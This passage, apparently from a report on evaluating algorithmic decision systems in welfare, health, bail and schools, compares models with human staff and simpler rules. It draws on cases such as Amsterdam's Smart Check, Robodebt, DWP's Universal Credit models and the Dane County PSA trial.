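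The threshold was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports found a much higher ratio of false alarms to missed cases than before, which fits the unrealistic mix of cases in the training data. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but that alone wouldn't show the model could choose cases better than the caseworkers.

The bias also reversed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Some of this may have been chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men out of equal numbers of applicants, women's risk would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% lower to 80% higher. The city would have needed a much larger pilot to be confident that the bias had reversed.

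The city also had no current figures for its caseworkers' bias. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center instead describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. The accounts may differ because, according to the register, an enforcement employee checked the applications that the model had flagged. That employee already knew the model had flagged them, so the check couldn't show which applications a caseworker working alone would have chosen.

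The comparison of hit rates has a similar weakness. If the city compared the pilot with earlier months, a change in who applied could have hidden an improvement or a decline. The city could have avoided both problems by having caseworkers screen a random share of applications without the model.

In November 2023, Amsterdam's head of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, shelved the project. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have shown whether the bias was real.

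Stopping was reasonable, because the pilot gave the city no evidence that the model was better than its staff. But the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that many of the objections to the model also apply to the caseworkers.

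### Rotterdam and Michigan

Rotterdam used a risk model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Journalists tested the model and found bias against groups including women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam has since stopped using it.

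The journalists found that Rotterdam's model treated some groups worse than others, but not whether caseworkers would have been fairer or found more incorrect claims. That comparison matters because Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased in a different direction from its first model. Rotterdam could have made the comparison by having caseworkers and the model each choose whom to investigate from the same list of recipients.

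The consequences in Michigan were much worse. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. It often sent suspected claimants a questionnaire and treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud, although many people had stopped checking their online accounts after their benefits ended. The agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center.

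The state later reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Only 15 of every 100 fraud findings by the software alone were correct, compared with 56 of every 100 when a person was involved. This isn't a fair test of human involvement, because the agency didn't assign cases at random and staff may have handled the clearer ones. The review also doesn't show how often staff wrongly accused people before MiDAS, which the state needed to know before it switched.

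A hit rate of 15% could be acceptable for choosing which files a caseworker should read, but it is disastrous when each flag leads straight to an accusation and a fine. An agency should therefore compare the whole process, including what happens after a flag. Testing MiDAS on a few hundred closed cases that staff had investigated would probably have exposed the problem before anyone was fined.

### Robodebt

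Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with a simple rule. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for a longer period, often the whole year. The scheme divided this income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person couldn't prove it wrong, the government claimed a debt.

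Suppose someone is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reports no income and receives benefits. They then find a job and earn A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the rule treats them as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight they were unemployed. The rule works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are unsteady.

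Before Robodebt, staff also used tax records to spot possible overpayments, but they often asked employers for the actual pay dates before claiming a debt. The new scheme left it to recipients to find old payslips, sometimes from years earlier, and so removed the check that had caught the rule's most predictable mistake.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission strongly criticised the scheme in its 2023 report.

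The government could have tested the averaging rule with data it already had, by applying the rule to several hundred old cases in which staff had obtained payslips and comparing the resulting debts with those based on the payslips. Anyone who uses a simple rule as a baseline for an AI system should test it the same way, because a rule that is easy to understand can still be badly wrong.

In a more recent British case, the tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for families its data wrongly showed had emigrated. According to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*, the National Audit Office found that 23,000 families wrongly lost their benefits, and that a shortage of experienced staff had led HMRC to drop checks against payroll tax records. A parent who is still on a British payroll probably hasn't emigrated, so those checks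 could have caught many of the mistakes.

### Targeted reviews in Britain

DWP uses simple rules to choose most of the Universal Credit claims it reviews, in a programme called Targeted Case Review. An agent asks the claimant for evidence, interviews them and corrects the payment if necessary. The programme started with seven agents in 2022 and had about 6,000 in 2024-25.

The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) compares its results with DWP's expectations:

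| Year | Claims reviewed | Expected hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 (from August) | 25,000 | 34% | 32% |
| 2023-24 | 202,000 | 25% | 24% |
| 2024-25 | 924,000 | 24% | 20% |

In 2024-25, DWP's random audit found errors in 24% of claims, so the targeted reviews apparently did worse than choosing claims at random. At an earlier parliamentary hearing, reported by Tech Monitor, the MP Jonathan Djanogly asked why DWP was paying for a programme that found errors in 30% of claims when random sampling found the same share. Neil Couling, the official in charge, replied that the hit rate could improve. It has since fallen, although some decline is normal as a programme grows and runs out of the most suspicious claims.

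DWP argues that the two figures are not comparable. The random audit counts any error of 10p or more, while the targeted reviews are aimed at larger ones. The objection is reasonable, since a rule that finds large overpayments could have a lower hit rate and still recover more money.

A more favourable DWP analysis from October 2024 concluded that targeting raised the share of reviewed claims with errors by about 12 percentage points. If that refers to the 24% hit rate in 2023-24, untargeted reviews would have found errors in about 12% of claims, and targeting would have doubled the hit rate. The National Audit Office doesn't explain how DWP calculated the gain, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

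DWP could show what its targeting rules add by publishing the hit rate and average overpayment for targeted and randomly selected claims. It already selects some claims for the programme at random, and the same agents can review both groups to the same standard. The programme's estimated savings of £581 million by March 2025 don't show what the rules add, because agents would also have found errors in 1.15 million randomly chosen claims.

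### The Universal Credit advances model

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. In 2024-25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. DWP uses a machine-learning model to flag risky requests, and a member of staff then decides whether to pay. It was the only machine-learning model DWP had in large-scale use when the department published its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

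DWP mixes requests the model has flagged with a random sample of unflagged ones, and sends them all to staff without the risk scores or any sign of which were flagged. This is a good design, because staff who know a request was flagged may look harder for a reason to refuse it.

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraud. However, half of this "random" sample consists of flagged requests. Suppose staff find fraud in a share *h* of the flagged requests and a share *l* of the unflagged ones. The fraud rate in an equal mix is (*h* + *l*)/2, so the model's advantage over it would be:

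*h* / ((*h* + *l*)/2) = 2*h*/(*h* + *l*)

This can't be more than 2, even if the unflagged requests contain no fraud. DWP must therefore have adjusted the sample, probably by giving the unflagged requests more weight because there are many more of them. That would be the right correction, but DWP doesn't describe it.

Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show what share of fraud the model finds. That share equals the model's advantage over random selection multiplied by the share of requests it flags. If the model flags 1% of requests, it finds 2.9% of the fraud, and it would have to flag about 17% to find half. DWP withholds the number of requests the model flags, saying that publishing operational details could help fraudsters.

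Random selection is also the weakest baseline available. Before the model, DWP required every claimant to attend an appointment and prove their circumstances before it paid an advance. In the model's official transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP mentions the appointments under "previous process" but doesn't say how much fraud they prevented. Under "alternatives considered", it says only that its other fraud controls complement the model, and it doesn't name any simpler rule that it tested.

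Those other controls seem to account for most of the fall in fraud. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first 18 months after it allowed online applications for advances. By 2024-25, its estimate of annual losses had fallen to between zero and £60 million. Yet the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. DWP told Parliament that its wider improvements had prevented far more fraud. Nobody has published the model's cost, and DWP told the National Audit Office that it can't separate this from its other spending on data analysis.

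A better baseline would therefore be the other controls without the model. DWP could estimate the model's contribution by checking how many of the 7,000 refused requests those controls would have stopped anyway.

The model clearly flags too many older claimants. Those aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flags were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The evidence that it flags too many non-UK nationals is weaker. They were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and the National Audit Office also considers them over-referred, but flags on the two groups were about equally likely to be correct. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce both gaps. It could also use the random sample to check whether staff wrongly refuse more requests from some groups, which would provide a human baseline for the model's bias.

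### The next British model

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023 and what share of these referrals staff had upheld. DWP answered that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be accurate, since the advances model sends requests to staff who decide on payment, but DWP gave no figures for that model either.

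A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, and that staff still made every decision. DWP had told auditors in 2025 that it was developing four more models, and the model being tested is probably the one meant to help find errors in existing Universal Credit claims.

This model would be unusually easy to compare with good baselines, because the programme already selects claims by simple rules and at random. DWP could have the AI, the rules and a random draw each choose 1,000 claims, then send them all to agents who don't know which method chose them. If the rules had a hit rate of 20% and the AI 24%, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead would run from about 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points. With 5,000 claims per method, it would narrow to about 2.4 to 5.6 points.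 The larger test's 15,000 reviews would be less than 2% of the number the programme carried out in 2024-25.

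## Trials that compare staff with the system and staff without it

DWP's new model only chooses which claims to review, so DWP can test it by sending the claims each method chooses to the same agents. A hospital warning score or a bail score advises the person who makes the decision, so the hospital or court has to measure both the score's accuracy and its effect on people's decisions.

Suppose 100 patients are going to deteriorate. Nurses would notice 70 of them without help. The AI flags 80, including 60 of the 70 the nurses would notice, so nurses and AI together could find 90. If the nurses trust the AI completely, they find 80 and miss the 10 they would have noticed but the AI did not flag. If they keep using their own judgement but dismiss three-quarters of the alerts about patients who look well to them, they find 75. If they dismiss those alerts and also stop watching patients who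 have no alert, they find 65, which is fewer than the 70 they would find without the AI.

Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone did better than both groups. In another study they cite, doctors with a language model made only slightly better diagnoses than doctors without one, and the model alone did better still.

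### Three arms and sometimes a fourth

The groups in a trial are called arms. In this invented example, a hospital measures how many deteriorating patients get treatment within an hour.

| Arm | Treated within an hour |
|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 60% |
| AI alone (a doctor goes to every patient it flags) | 66% |
| Nurses with the AI | 72% |
| Nurses with a checklist | 68% |

Nurses do 12 percentage points better with the AI than without it, but a checklist without the AI gives them eight of those points. Without the checklist arm, the hospital would credit the AI with the whole improvement, though most of it came from prompting nurses to look again at their patients. Nurses using the AI also do six points better than the AI alone, so the hospital should keep nurses in the process.

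A trial needs the checklist arm whenever a simple rule could prompt the same action at about the same time. Sepsis alerts are an example, since an alert based on three signs changed treatment in the Saudi trial. The extra arm is unnecessary if the nurses already use the checklist, because the "nurses alone" arm then includes it.

The checklist arm makes a trial more expensive because the trial has to detect a smaller difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 72%, the hospital needs about 240 patients in each arm. For a rise from 68% to 72%, it needs about 2,050. Those four points are the benefit the AI adds over the checklist, but a company selling the AI may not want to pay for a trial large enough to detect them.

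Few hospitals would let software act alone on real patients, but they can often estimate how well it would perform alone by recording its output for every case and checking later whether it was right.

### Designs from weakest to strongest

A silent run is the weakest design for this purpose, because it can't show how staff would respond to the scores. It suits the period before launch, when the hospital still needs to check whether the score is accurate and the software works.

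A before-and-after study compares the months before a launch with the months after it. The effect of a flu season or a change of staff in those months can be mistaken for an effect of the AI. This design suits an organisation that has to switch everywhere at once, perhaps because all its wards share one records system. Data from a similar hospital that isn't switching make the study much stronger. If prompt treatment rises from 60% to 70% at the hospital with the AI, and from 61% to 67% at the other one, the AI probably accounts for about four of the ten points of improvement.

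A staggered rollout, like the one in the Saudi trial, uses the sites still waiting for the system as the control group. It suits alerts that a whole ward sees, because a nurse who learns from alerts about some patients may treat the others differently too. It can also persuade managers to agree to a trial when they want every site to have the system eventually. Its weakness is that conditions may change between the early and late months, as they did in the pandemic.

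Random assignment of cases or staff gives the strongest evidence, because only chance determines who gets the AI's help. Randomizing cases works well when each one gets a separate decision, as in a bail hearing. But the same judge then handles cases with and without the AI's score, and may apply lessons from the scored cases to the others.

Assigning each staff member to work either with or without the system avoids most of that problem, but it requires many people because some are much better at the job than others. Suppose eight caseworkers decide 50 cases each, four of them with the AI and four without. To allow for differences between people, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per person and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from who decided the case. If ρ is 0.1, the 400 cases provide only about as much information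 as 68 independent ones.

A crossover trial recovers much of this loss. Each person works with the AI in some weeks and without it in others, so researchers can compare each person's work in the two conditions. But it also brings back the risk that people carry lessons from one condition to the other.

### Judges with a risk score

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA scores defendants using their age, current charge and criminal history. A second formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, which requires no payment. In a random half of first hearings, the court commissioner (the judicial officer who decides) and the lawyers for both sides could see the scores and the recommendation.

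In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| Decision and recommendation | Commissioner could not see the PSA (943 cases) | Commissioner could see the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Commissioner releases, PSA recommends bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
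| Commissioner sets bail, PSA recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Agreement with the PSA rose from about 70% to 75%. The share of defendants facing cash bail hardly changed (25.2% and 25.6%), so the PSA affected who faced bail more than how many did.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels for the defendants who faced bail. Random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in mistakes without knowing the total. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each arm:

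| Invented example | Released | New offence | No new offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 700 | 170 | 530 |
| With the score | 680 | 160 | 520 |

With the score, commissioners release ten fewer people who go on to offend and ten fewer who stay out of trouble. Random assignment gave both arms about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so ten more of these people must have faced bail unnecessarily in the arm with the score. The two changes cancel out, so the score hasn't reduced the total number of mistakes.

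In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the total number of mistakes, in unnecessary bail, or in releases followed by an offence.

They also estimated what would have happened if commissioners had always followed the PSA's recommendations. The records show whether defendants offended when the commissioner released them despite a recommendation of bail, but not whether defendants given bail despite a recommendation of release would have offended if released. The researchers therefore allowed for every possibility in the second group, from none offending to all. Across that whole range, always following the PSA would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than commissioners imposed.

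Whether this makes the PSA worse overall depends on how harmful unnecessary bail is. For missed court dates, commissioners alone were clearly better than the PSA alone if one unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as harmful as one missed date. For violent crime, commissioners alone were clearly better if one unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as harmful as one violent crime. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

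The same method works for any system that can make a recommendation from the stored records. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the language model Llama 3, whose recommendations were also harsher than the commissioners' decisions and would have led to more unnecessary bail. Llama 3 is now old, but the interim data are public, so other researchers could test a newer model on the same cases without running another trial.

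### Decisions that changed and outcomes that did not

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, by Griffin, Danser and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in January 2024. Seeing the PSA changed commissioners' decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they could see the PSA and 58% when they couldn't. Most of the difference came from commissioners setting bail of $500 or less more often.

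These decisions made no measurable difference to what defendants did. In the arm with the PSA, 28% of cases involved a new crime, compared with 27% in the other arm. The two arms also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. One is that the PSA was bad at identifying risky defendants in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they faced bail. If so, even a perfect score would have prevented few crimes, because commissioners would have used it to decide who faced bail, which rarely changes what defendants do.

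The interim analysis also has this limitation, because it counts bail as the correct decision for anyone who would have offended after release on a signature. A commissioner could make the correct decision every time without preventing any offences. A trial should therefore measure outcomes as well as the accuracy of decisions.

An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, though there were some signs that the PSA made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. *Man and machine* likewise concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

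The PSA is a points rule, so the trial compared commissioners alone with commissioners using a checklist. The trial doesn't show what a more complex AI score would add. But if bail rarely changes behaviour in Dane County, a more accurate score would probably not help much there either.

### Members of the public with chatbots

In an Oxford-led study, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. They also tested the models alone. Between August and October 2024, each person completed up to two of ten medical scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

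The transcripts help to explain why people with chatbots did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition:

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model talks to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 35% |

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. A larger problem came after the chatbots replied. They typically mentioned about two conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and the conditions participants picked were hardly more likely to be right. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other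 to lie down in a dark room.

The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time on average, and participants across all four arms did so 43% of the time. The models had an advantage because they received a complete description that doctors had written. A real patient has no such description to give a chatbot, so a health service could not get the AI-alone result just by removing the user's judgement.

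The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. They did poorly on different scenarios than real people did, so a developer couldn't have used the simulations to find out where people would struggle.

Several studies have tested newer models on similar questions. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage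 failure* (2026) argues that such failures depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

None of these three studies involved members of the public, so they can't show whether newer models have fixed the problem that Bean and colleagues found. A newer model might reduce both kinds of loss through better questions and one clear recommendation, but testing this requires real users. It would also be worth adding an arm with a symptom form that gives fixed advice, since a form covers every important symptom, including those the user wouldn't think to mention.

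### Unemployment claims in Colorado

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits after leaving a job, a state adjudicator may have to send the worker or the employer questions about why the worker left. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. The Stanford researchers built it with the state and the US Department of Labor by training a small version of Llama 3 on past cases. The data could not leave the state's secure computer system, so they used open models that could run inside it.

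Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, switching each week between using the tool and working without it. Two adjudicators handled each claim with the tool, and two handled it without. Reviewers from the state's quality team then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the state had originally sent.

| Drafts compared | Pairs | Reviewers' preference |
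|---|---|---|
| Staff with AI and staff alone | 750 | No clear preference |
| Staff with AI and AI alone | 202 | Staff with AI, strongly |
| AI alone and original questions | 90 | AI 54%, original 31% |
| Staff alone and original questions | 105 | Staff 56%, original 26% |

Adjudicators working with the AI beat the original questions, but those working without it beat them by an even larger margin, so taking part in the trial seems to have improved their work. They had no backlog and a convenient screen, they may have been unusually skilled, and they knew researchers were watching. Comparing the AI-assisted work only with past records would have made the AI look like a clear success, even though the improvement may have come from these other factors.

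The tool saved only four seconds per draft on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjudicators spent about as long editing the AI's questions as they saved on writing them. All eight still called the tool useful, and half believed it saved them time, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought it.

Magesh and colleagues somewhat overstate the AI's performance. They write that the AI significantly outperformed the original questions, but the p-value was 0.1, which is weak evidence. They also conclude that it performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, although the reviewers favoured adjudicators working alone over the AI alone.

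The most promising result comes from two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the AI, and the gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared. This could matter to claimants, whose benefits shouldn't depend on who handles their case. But the researchers grouped these adjudicators by their survey answers, and there were only two of them, so the result needs a trial with more adjudicators, especially new ones.

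The researchers found no sign that staff trusted the tool too much or too little. Adjudicators submitted the AI's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. These rates are only indirect evidence, though, because an unchanged draft may have been a good one. A more direct test would put deliberate mistakes in some drafts and count how many the adjudicators catch.

The trial had no arm with a simpler tool, though a shared list of standard questions was an obvious candidate. Many adjudicators already keep their own lists and copy from them. A good shared list might have helped the two weaker adjudicators as much as the AI did. The trial also didn't test a newer model, and a better one might need less editing.

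### Losing the control group

An organisation that gives everyone the system at once can no longer measure what its staff would do without it, as Amsterdam found when it tried to compare its welfare model with its caseworkers. Dane County avoided this during its trial but gave up its control group soon afterwards. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would provide the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020. The final results, four years later, showed no benefit. Commissioners may still use the PSA, according to Dane County CJC's *2024 Year in Review*.

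The county could have kept withholding the PSA in a random 10% of hearings until the results arrived. This would have taken little effort and shown whether the PSA's effect changed as commissioners got used to it.

### Chatbots in the control group

Staff in the control group may use chatbots anyway, which makes an AI tool look less useful than it is. Suppose a tool improves results by ten percentage points for people who use it. If 80% of the AI group use the tool and 30% of the control group use an equally good chatbot, the measured difference is 10 × (0.8 − 0.3), or five points. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect an effect half as large.

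Regrouping people by what they used can bias the comparison, because those who choose to use a chatbot may be more skilled or have harder cases. A better correction keeps the original groups and divides the difference in results by the difference in use, which here gives 5/0.5, or ten points. This works only if the tool and the chatbot are equally helpful and being in the AI arm has no other effect. It also requires accurate records of who used what, and staff may not report using a chatbot if their employer has banned them.

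Chatbots belong in the control group if they are part of the existing process. Most of the Oxford control group relied on search engines or trusted health websites. If the study were repeated today with the same instructions, the control group might well include more chatbot users, which would change the baseline.

### Updates and outages

A developer may also change the model during a trial. Suppose the first version improves results by six points, and an update halfway through makes them two points worse than they would be without AI. The trial will show an average gain of two points, although neither version had that effect, and the hospital will be using the harmful version when the trial ends.

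Researchers can keep the system from changing during a trial by fixing its exact version in advance. Specifying only the product name is not enough, because the developer can change the model behind it. If an update is unavoidable, for example because it repairs a security flaw, the researchers should record the date and keep assigning new cases to both arms. They can then compare each version with control cases from the same weeks, although each comparison will have fewer cases.

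Outages raise a similar problem. In the Oxford study, Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because a technical fault stopped GPT-4o and Llama 3 from replying to them. That was reasonable for a study of how people use a working chatbot, but a hospital testing a product for its wards should keep such cases in the results, because its nurses will have to cope with the same failures.

Keeping the same version throughout a trial also has a drawback: the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. The Oxford team collected its data in 2024 and published in February 2026. An organisation can reduce the delay by keeping the cases, instructions and scoring method ready for the next version. Colorado could give its adjudicators a newer model in the same secure system, but it would need to run a new control group at the same time, since the old one may have had more experienced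 staff or more time for each claim.

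## Deciding whether a measured gain justifies deployment

A hospital can learn from a good trial roughly how much better its nurses do with an AI score than with a checklist. It still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost and whether the same money would help patients more elsewhere.

### What the gain has to pay for

In the invented comparison of 10,000 people, the AI's lead over the checklist was 22 net true positives, meaning true cases after a deduction for false alarms. A hospital that assesses 40,000 patients a year would gain about 88. Suppose the AI adds these costs:

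| Extra yearly cost of the AI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Licence | $150,000 |
| Connecting it to patient records and fixing data errors | $60,000 |
| Local testing and monitoring | $50,000 |
| Staff training and time | $30,000 |
| Complaints and reviews | $10,000 |
| Total | $300,000 |

Each net true positive then costs about $3,400. But the 95% interval for the AI's lead ran from 1 to 44 net true positives per 10,000 people, so the cost of each could be anywhere from $1,700 to $75,000. The AI also flags 1,200 fewer patients a year, but the hospital shouldn't count this as a separate saving if it already included staff time in the harm of a false alarm.

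Some drawbacks of deployment aren't financial, such as the erosion of expertise, which Recht lists among the shortcomings of algorithmic systems. Nurses who stop using the checklist may get worse at it, which would make the AI harder to remove later.

Appeals can be expensive when a decision takes something away from a person. Suppose a welfare agency refuses 2,000 claims a year and 400 people appeal. If a clerk can recheck a decision made with a points rule in half an hour, but rechecking an AI score takes a caseworker and a data specialist five hours in total, the AI adds 1,800 hours of work a year, about one full-time job. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that a proper appeals process can use up the savings expected from automation. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to have a satisfactory appeals process.

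People can also plan around a rule they know. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people, so people could work out roughly when their turn would come. Under a complex risk model, they would have had to wait to be notified.

### Interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* makes the best-known case for models that people can follow. A black box is a model that people can't follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's team at Duke matched the performance of COMPAS with a few rules.

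Rudin argues that black-box models seldom perform much better than interpretable ones on ordinary records with meaningful inputs. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple. Some companies offer a second, simpler model to explain the black box. An explanation that matches the black box in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and one that always matched could replace the black box. Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

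According to Wang and colleagues, the credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than regressions, and kept the regressions because they were easier to interpret.

The decision is harder when a black box really is more accurate. In the Yale study, eCART at its high threshold caught more deteriorations than NEWS with fewer flags. Not all of the extra patients would have benefited, but a hospital that refused eCART because nurses can't check its arithmetic might let some of them die. The New York bail simulations suggested that an algorithm could greatly reduce jailing without increasing crime. Recht notes that as early as the 1920s, Ernest Burgess hoped counting factors would support a more liberal parole system.

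Human judgement isn't very transparent either. Judges can give reasons, but the magistrates in Harris County often disagreed about similar cases. Recht cites a second review, which compared clinicians with statistical methods on 48 predictions. The statistical methods did better on 52% of them and clinicians on 10%, with the rest about equal.

Most of this evidence favours formulas over unaided staff, and a short formula is interpretable. A court or hospital that refuses a black box gives up only the black box's advantage over the best interpretable model, so it should build that model and measure the advantage before deciding. I would accept a black box with a smaller advantage on a hospital ward than in a courtroom, because a patient loses little from an unnecessary visit by a doctor, while a defendant who goes to jail needs to be able to challenge the score.

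### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Making predictions more accurate is useful only if the service lacks accurate predictions. By 2015, over half of US public schools had a system for predicting which students would drop out. Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It used more than 40 factors, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate each student's chance of graduating on time, and labelled about 11% of students high-risk.

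In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared a system's risk scores for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether the students later graduated. The system ranked students well, with an AUROC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of medium-risk and under 70% of high-risk students.

To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just above or just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students were otherwise very similar, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off would probably come from the label and any help it prompted. The label appeared to raise graduation by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect. The estimate also applies only to students near the cut-off, and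 it isn't a comparison between having the system and having none. An earlier randomised trial of a warning system in 73 Midwestern schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

Schools may not have known what to do with the scores. The state advised them to look at high-risk students first but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, gave no set instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help students received.

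Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether schools needed individual scores. They used the same method to train two models, one on all the data and the other only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and average income. From about 40,000 test students, they selected the 11% that each model rated least likely to graduate. Of the students selected with the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those selected with the school-level model.

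Whether this gap matters for choosing whom to help depends on how tutoring works, though Perdomo and colleagues consider it irrelevant. If tutoring raises every chosen student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces about 220 extra graduates from either group of 4,400. If it instead gets one in eight would-be dropouts to graduate, it produces about 215 from the first group and 176 from the second. It is hard to know which assumption is closer to the truth without records of the help students received.

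The school-level model overlooks struggling students in good schools, but it points to remedies for a whole school, such as smaller classes. Juan Perdomo, the lead author, told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts. The researchers conclude that Wisconsin mainly lacks reliable ways to help students.

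The Wisconsin researchers warn against applying their result to places such as New York City, because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), by Shirali and others, describes a mathematical model consistent with this warning. In the model, choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

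### More places or better predictions

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a way to compare better prediction with helping more people. If the benefit of help is normally distributed, the average gain across the whole population is:

αμ + γσφ(*z*)

Here α is the share of people who get help, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benefit. γ is the square root of the share of variation that the model explains, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, the point with a share α of the distribution above it.

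Suppose a district has 10,000 students and 200 tutoring places. Tutoring raises test scores by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the current model explains 4% of the variation in benefit.

| Option | Total gain in test points |
|---|---|
| 200 places, chosen at random | 400 |
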